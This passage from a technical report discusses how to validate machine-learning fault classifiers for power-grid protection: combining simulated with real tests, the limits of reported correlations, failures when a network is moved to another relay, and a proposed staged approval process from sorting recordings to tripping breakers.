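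The second and third rows used the same robot, policy and simulator. Most of the correlation came from the fourth starting position, which was difficult both in reality and in simulation. Among the three easier positions, the simulator could not predict which attempts would go wrong. A grid simulator might similarly show that high-resistance faults are harder than others without predicting which of them a classifier will miss.

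By the formula, a ρ of 0.72 should save about half of the real tests, but the savings for the arm were smaller. Badithela and colleagues did not use a coefficient, and they calculated wider confidence intervals that are guaranteed to be valid for small samples. The wider intervals seem justified, because when they tested a method like Luo and colleagues', its narrower intervals could become less reliable as they added simulated cases.

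For the car, 138 real drives through intersections combined with simulated drives gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives alone. The simulator rebuilt each recorded scene and ran the same driving software in it, so the nearest vehicle was probably at almost the same distance as in the real drive. With a ρ of 0.995, the gain could have been about a hundredfold, but the 781 additional simulated drives were too few to reach it.

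Luo and colleagues tried to improve the walking test's result by training a small model on 50 of the 200 pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one. This raised ρ to 0.62. But those 50 pairs could not then be used in the estimate, whose variance fell by only 6%.

The approach is still spreading. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a test protocol for delicate robot tasks that uses the same estimate to combine real and simulated trials. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls for checking simulated evaluations against paired real outcomes.

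### A correlation across models is not ρ

The gain formula requires a correlation that measures whether one finished classifier fails on the same events in simulation and in the field. Most correlations that researchers report for simulators measure something else, so they can't be used in the formula. Kordowich and colleagues' 0.92, for example, is a correlation across 1,000 sets of input features at one substation.

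The correlation across classifiers can be completely different from ρ, the correlation across individual events. Suppose three classifiers have error rates of 2%, 4% and 8% both in simulation and in reality. The correlation across classifiers is 1. But if each classifier's simulated errors fall on different faults from its real errors, ρ is about zero and the simulated cases don't reduce the number of real events needed. Error rates are averages over many events, so they can match even when the results for individual events don't. The grid study had no paired events because its simulated and real tasks were different.

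The same applies to the 0.989 that Jeon and colleagues reported for eight robot policies. *Beckmann World Models* (2026) includes 300 paired trials for each of seven policies, but its published correlation uses only the seven averages. Researchers could use such data to calculate ρ for each policy separately, which would be more useful to someone trying to reduce the number of real tests.

### Why rare failures gain the least

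A utility that wants to measure an error rate of about 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points needs about 15,000 real faults if it doesn't use a simulator. A simulator with a ρ of 0.5 would reduce this to 11,500, and one with a ρ of 0.9 would reduce it to 2,900. But the classifier would make only about three errors on those 2,900 faults, which is too few to establish that ρ is 0.9.

With fewer pairs, the method can fail without warning. At an error rate of 0.1%, there is a 61% chance that 500 paired faults include no real errors. When that happens, the correction subtracts the simulated error rate on the paired faults from a similar rate on the other simulated faults, so the estimate is close to zero whatever the true rate is.

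A simulator is least likely to reproduce the errors that matter most. If the simulator leaves out the distorted current from a saturated transformer, the classifier will fail on the real recording but succeed on the simulated copy, which lowers ρ. Luo and colleagues limit their method to average performance and say that developers must test rare, severe outcomes and known failure modes separately.

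On the grid, prediction-powered estimates would probably work better for fault location than for missed trips. Every recorded fault with a confirmed position gives a location error in kilometres, so 100 such faults provide 100 measurements, but they may include no missed trips. A utility could replay those faults, calculate ρ directly and find out within months whether its simulator reduces the number of real tests it needs.

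## What to require before a grid classifier informs decisions

A utility can work out how much evidence a claim needs by counting events, but it still has to decide what kind of evidence to collect and what the classifier may do in the meantime.

### Three answers

One view is that simulation and laboratory tests are enough. Nobody prominent seems to argue this for learned models specifically, but it follows from how utilities accept conventional relays. The manufacturer tests each relay model against common requirements, a third party assesses whether it conforms, and the utility installs it without waiting for years of faults at the site. On this view, requiring years of field data from a neural network holds it to a higher standard than a conventional relay.

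Another answer is that field evidence must come first, because nobody can work out from a learned model's design how it will behave between test points. Oelhaf and colleagues come close to this position when they argue that public datasets, released code and high scores do not by themselves provide evidence for deployment. Their scoping review calls for validation under realistic conditions, including pilot projects with utilities.

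Third, the evidence required should increase with the harm an error could cause, as in the FDA's approach to model risk. The grid industry already grades errors this way. Since 2024, NERC has given misoperations an impact score based on voltage, equipment, cause and type of error, according to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). The highest score in the western grid since 2020 went to a slow trip during a fault on 345 kV equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, similarly urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

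The third answer seems right, but it leaves open which tests each level of harm should require. That depends on how far the relay precedent applies to grid classifiers.

### What relay tests establish

| Test | What it establishes for a conventional relay | What it leaves open for a learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Type test with artificial signals | The relay follows its stated principle | Behaviour between the test points |
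| Playback of recorded faults | The relay handles these faults, and engineers can trace an error to a setting or function | Behaviour on other faults, and often the reason for an error |
| Commissioning at the site | This relay has the right wiring, settings and communication links | Whether what the model learned suits this site |

A distance relay's boundary depends on only a few settings, so a few artificial faults can check it. By contrast, a small fault detector trained for *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues, 2026) takes 2,880 numbers as input and has about 770,000 adjustable parameters.

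Playback testing carries over better to classifiers, because developers can run a classifier on thousands of recordings without special hardware. However, errors are harder to trace in a neural network than in a relay.

Of the practices used for conventional relays, commissioning tests carry over least to neural networks. FERC and NERC's *Joint Review of Protection System Commissioning Programs* (2021) recommends testing every combination of phases. One company tested only faults from phase A to ground and three-phase faults, so it could have missed an error in the logic for phase B. With fixed logic, a single phase-B test is a good check. If a neural network correctly names one phase-B fault, this shows that its inputs are connected in the right order, but it is little evidence that the network will name the next phase-B fault correctly.

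The precedent also depends more on field evidence than the first answer suggests. FERC and NERC staff estimated that 18% to 36% of recorded misoperations came from problems that commissioning should have caught. WECC attributes 57% of the western grid's 2024 misoperations to human error. Relays perform as well as they do partly because utilities count these failures and correct them. In ReliabilityFirst's region, the misoperation rate was above 11% from 2016 through 2019 and fell to 7.2% by 2024.

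Utilities have also wanted field experience with relays that work in a new way. Pepco at first used its high-impedance detectors only to raise alarms, and NamPower installed ultra-high-speed relays for monitoring. A learned classifier is at least as unfamiliar, so these precedents support requiring it to pass laboratory tests first and then undergo a field trial.

### Moving a model to another relay

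When a utility installs a conventional relay on a different line, an engineer calculates new settings from the line's properties. There is no equivalent calculation for a trained network. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues measured what happens when someone moves a network to a different line without adjusting it.

Researchers simulated a 110 kV grid with three substations and eight relays. For each relay, they trained a network on that relay's measurements to detect a fault anywhere on the grid, then tested the network at all eight relays without changing its threshold.

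| Where they tested the network | False alarms (% of fault-free windows) | Missed faults (% of fault windows) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the relay that supplied its training data | 8.8% | 39.9% | 0.730 |
| At the other seven relays, on average | 34.1% | 31.8% | 0.734 |

The F1 score stayed almost the same while false alarms nearly quadrupled. One reason is that 68% of the windows contained a fault, so false alarms had little effect on precision. If only 1% of windows contained a fault, still far more than on a real grid, the same change in error rates would cut F1 from about 0.12 to 0.04.

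Errors also depended on which substation a network was moved from and to. Networks trained at the middle substation gave false alarms in 67% of fault-free windows at the two outer substations, while moving networks between relays within a substation changed little. The researchers also measured how much the network's internal representations of data from two relays differed, but this did not reliably predict the errors. A utility should therefore test a network at each new site, even if the data look similar.

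The size of the effect may be different for better detectors. This network was deliberately simple, used unscaled measurements, and missed two fifths of fault windows even at its own relay. Still, the result is a good reason to set separate limits for false alarms and missed faults, and to test at each site.

### A staged requirement

The requirement below is this report's own proposal, and no standard or regulator has adopted it. It combines the grid evidence with practices from medicine, driving and robotics. Its limits are judgements that a utility or regulator could reasonably change.

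| Use | Evidence | Failure that stops promotion | Change that sends the model back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting recordings | A random held-out sample of field recordings with independent labels | More errors than the existing method on any common type of fault | Retraining, or a new type of recorder |
| Advising operators and crews | A year in shadow mode at the sites concerned, including harmless disturbances, with an option to abstain | Too many wrong reports, or frequent abstentions where people most need help | The same changes, plus new inverters, instrument transformers or network layouts |
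| Blocking or tripping | Pooled field records, tests on the actual hardware, and a conventional relay in parallel | An error that engineers can't explain, or one that many devices could make at once | Any of these changes, or a change to the relay in parallel |

Simulation comes before all three stages because it finds gross errors with the fewest resources. A model that fails on simulated noise or a missing channel doesn't need further testing.

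To illustrate the stages, suppose a utility's recorders capture 1,200 faults and 6,000 harmless disturbances a year. The utility wants a classifier to identify the phases involved in a fault, so that its existing impedance calculation can estimate where repair crews should look. Keeping the conventional calculation is sensible. In a test on *PROTECT-90*, Oelhaf and colleagues' network identified fault types with an F1 of 0.991, but its average location error was 10.2% of the line's length. A conventional method that used measurements from both ends of the line located faults more accurately.

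### Sorting recordings

The utility picks 400 recorded faults at random from substations and years the developers did not use. It keeps irregular waveforms in the sample and takes the labels from crew reports and relays at both ends of the line.

The classifier gets 12 wrong, or 3%, with a confidence interval from about 1.6% to 5.2%. The existing method gets 32 wrong. Six of the classifier's errors are among the 30 faults that involve two phases and the ground, which it confuses with faults between two phases. The classifier still passes because the existing method gets seven of those 30 wrong, but engineers open every recording that the classifier puts in either class.

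Mistakes cost little here, so 400 recordings are plenty. A utility could reasonably accept fewer.

### Advising operators and crews

Next the classifier runs in shadow mode on every new recording for a year, which covers each season's weather and switching once. For each event, the utility stores the waveform, the model version, and the classifier's score and answer, then compares the answer with the relay records and the crews' findings. Engineers review every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, because the classifier and the relay could both be wrong even when they agree.

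For each recording the classifier can name a fault type, report that there is no fault, or abstain. Abstaining leaves the operator with the existing method, which is safer than bad advice. But a classifier could also achieve a tiny error rate by answering only the easy cases, so the utility has to track two figures:

coverage = faults on which the model gives an answer ÷ all faults

share of wrong reports = wrong fault reports ÷ all fault reports

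Before the trial starts, the utility decides that at most 5% of fault reports may be wrong. In the first year, the classifier names a type for 1,020 of the 1,200 faults, a coverage of 85%, and gets ten of them wrong. It also reports a fault in 90 of the 6,000 harmless disturbances. In total, 100 of its 1,110 fault reports are wrong, or 9%, so it fails the trial.

The classifier would have passed a test on faults alone, with a measured error of 1%. In its guidance, CISA similarly tells operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives.

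Most of the false reports come from transformers switching on, so the developers add recordings of these events to the training data. In the second year, the classifier makes 20 false reports and again names the wrong fault type ten times. That makes 30 of 1,040 reports wrong, or 2.9%, and the top of the confidence interval, about 4.1%, is within the limit.

The utility also checks which faults the classifier abstained on. If they were mostly faint faults on long rural lines, where crews search longest, the advice would be accurate but not much help. Once crews start receiving the advice, a randomised trial could show whether it helps them find faults sooner.

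### Blocking or tripping

A few years later someone proposes that the classifier should trip breakers. Its good record with crews is weak evidence that it can do this, because it worked from complete recordings with no time limit and would now have to decide from about one cycle of waveform. Oelhaf and colleagues note that a short window doesn't guarantee a fast decision, since signal processing adds delay. The new version therefore has to start again with held-out recordings, followed by tests on the actual hardware and another period in shadow mode.

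Keeping a conventional relay in parallel helps, but how much depends on how the utility combines the two devices:

- If either device can trip the breaker, the pair misses only the faults that both miss, but it makes the false trips of both.
- If both must agree, the pair makes a false trip only when both are wrong, but it misses every fault that either one misses.

If the utility lets either the classifier or the existing relays trigger a trip, the classifier's 20 false reports a year become 20 false trips, even if it keeps its old accuracy. At rates similar to the western grid's, the existing relays would misoperate about 55 times in 1,200 operations a year, and about six of those misoperations would be missed or slow trips. The classifier would therefore prevent at most about six missed or slow trips a year while causing 20 false ones.

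That could still be worthwhile, since WECC regards missed and slow trips as more severe. But the faults that relays miss are likely to be unusual ones, and the classifier may abstain on those too. If it caught only three, there would be nearly seven false trips for each fault caught. Six faults a year are also too few to judge by, because even if the classifier caught them all, its true success rate on such faults could be as low as 61%. This stage therefore needs data shared between utilities. Ten similar utilities would together have about 60 of these faults a year.

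The utility can also limit what the classifier does alone, for example by allowing a trip only when a sensitive conventional element also detects something abnormal. If that element does not respond to nine in ten of the harmless disturbances that the classifier mistakes for faults, false trips fall from 20 a year to two, or one in 3,000 disturbances. Showing that the combined rate is no higher than this would take about 9,000 disturbances without a false trip, or 18 months at this utility. The drawback is that the classifier can no longer trip for faults too faint for the conventional element to detect.

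Identical classifiers can make the same error across the network, so the utility might let them open no more than two breakers in total within ten minutes. After that, they could only raise alarms until an engineer has looked at the recordings.

When a classifier blocks a relay from tripping because it has wrongly classified a fault as a harmless disturbance, the fault stays connected. The classifier should therefore be able to delay a relay only briefly, and should never be able to block backup protection.

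### Changes that send a model back

Oelhaf and colleagues point out in their four-grid benchmark that strong results on one grid don't show how a model will behave with a different network, voltage, layout, operating condition or set of sensors. Approval should therefore lapse when any of these changes.

Suppose a large solar plant connects near two of the utility's substations while the classifier is advising crews, and the classifier's abstentions there rise from 15% to 40% of faults. The classifier goes back to shadow mode at those two substations, and their crews return to the old method. It keeps advising crews in the rest of the network.

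Retraining affects every site, so the new version has to go through testing again at all of them, though the old version can keep advising crews in the meantime. The new version must pass on all the stored recordings that the developers didn't use to retrain it. It then runs in shadow mode next to the old version, which makes any new mistake easy to spot. Waymo's August 2025 release, which made its cars drive past school buses, shows why a good record with one version isn't enough to trust the next.

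Changes in network layout are harder to handle because operators switch lines in and out every day, and a model that had to be retested each time would be useless. A workable rule is to approve the model for the layouts that occurred during shadow mode and have it abstain in all others. CISA also recommends setting thresholds in advance at which a plant reverts to its non-AI system. A sudden rise in abstentions or in disagreements with the relays would be a natural trigger.

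### What utilities do in 2026

Utilities currently use AI mostly where mistakes do limited harm, and none of the examples below involves a learned model opening a breaker. The trade magazine POWER describes slow adoption of lower-risk tools such as customer-service chatbots, billing automation and forecasting. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections and finding possible equipment problems early, and that the New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data on vegetation.

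Regulators don't yet have a complete record of how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and provide their policies for it. The commission's concerns include misconfiguration, lack of transparency and "functional brittleness". Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by humans, so a fault classifier would belong on the list even if it only sorted files. The commission plans to compare the utilities' procedures with common AI governance frameworks. An inventory won't show whether any particular model works, but regulators need to know a model exists before they can ask for its shadow-mode results.

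Many utilities might struggle to supply such results. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI. The article quotes an expert who says most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why.

For a fault classifier, the first two parts are easy. One second of six channels at the French recorders' sampling rate takes about 77 kilobytes, so the invented utility's 7,200 events would need less than a gigabyte a year. If the utility also keeps each version of the model, it can rerun any decision and get the same answer. Explaining that answer is much harder. CISA calls it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial control. Explanation matters most for tripping, where an error that nobody can explain should stop approval.

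Protection engineers are used to working in stages. POWER's *A Phased Framework for Adaptive Protection Migration in DER-Heavy Transmission Substations* (2026) sets out four phases for moving old substations to adaptive protection, which adjusts relay settings as the grid changes. The phases run from an initial assessment to coordination over a wide area.

### Can utilities afford this?

The first two stages are fairly cheap for a utility that already has recorders, and most of the cost is labelling. If an engineer needs 15 minutes per recording, the sample of 400 takes 100 hours. In shadow mode the relays label most events automatically, and reviewing a tenth of the 7,200 events would take another 180 hours a year. A utility with poor records would have to spend more, but it would also know little about how well its present method works.

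The third stage is expensive, and a small utility could not complete it alone. Pooling records would spread the cost, but utilities treat recordings as confidential and label them in different ways. Utilities also have little reason to go first, because the first one pays for evidence that all the others can use. Roberts (2026), in *Why can't utilities innovate?*, says that every utility wants to be third in line for a new grid technology, which leaves many tools stuck in "pilot purgatory". PG&E's Quinn Nakayama, a guest on the same podcast, proposes paying someone to go first. For fault classifiers, a regulator could make such a payment conditional on the utility sharing its labelled recordings, including those of harmless disturbances.

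If nobody will pay for the third stage, the classifier can continue to advise people, which loses little for ordinary short circuits.

### The cost of waiting

The objection about delay is stronger. Advocates of AI tools for the grid say that years of rejections by regulators have discouraged utilities from pursuing them, according to E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient*. Some of these advocates have products to sell, but delay can do harm when existing protection misses a fault. If PG&E had kept tripping switched off on its downed-conductor detectors in 2024 while it collected more evidence, some of the fires they probably prevented might have started.

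Sending alarms to operators avoids part of this problem, because they can act on them, as PPL's operators did. So even in shadow mode, an operator should see any alarm about a possible live wire on the ground from the first day, although this makes the trial less tidy.

Alarms won't always be fast enough, because a fallen wire can start a fire before anyone has checked the alarm. For these faults, a utility could reasonably allow automatic trips before the third stage is complete, on lines where the fire risk is high and relays are known to miss such faults. The permission should cover only the fire season and end automatically unless the record supports renewing it. It should also set a limit on false trips in advance, because outages do harm too, including to people who depend on medical equipment at home. The utility and its regulator would have to decide how many false trips are acceptable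 given the fires prevented.

The same argument doesn't work for ordinary short circuits. Relays already clear most of them quickly, so another year of testing costs little.
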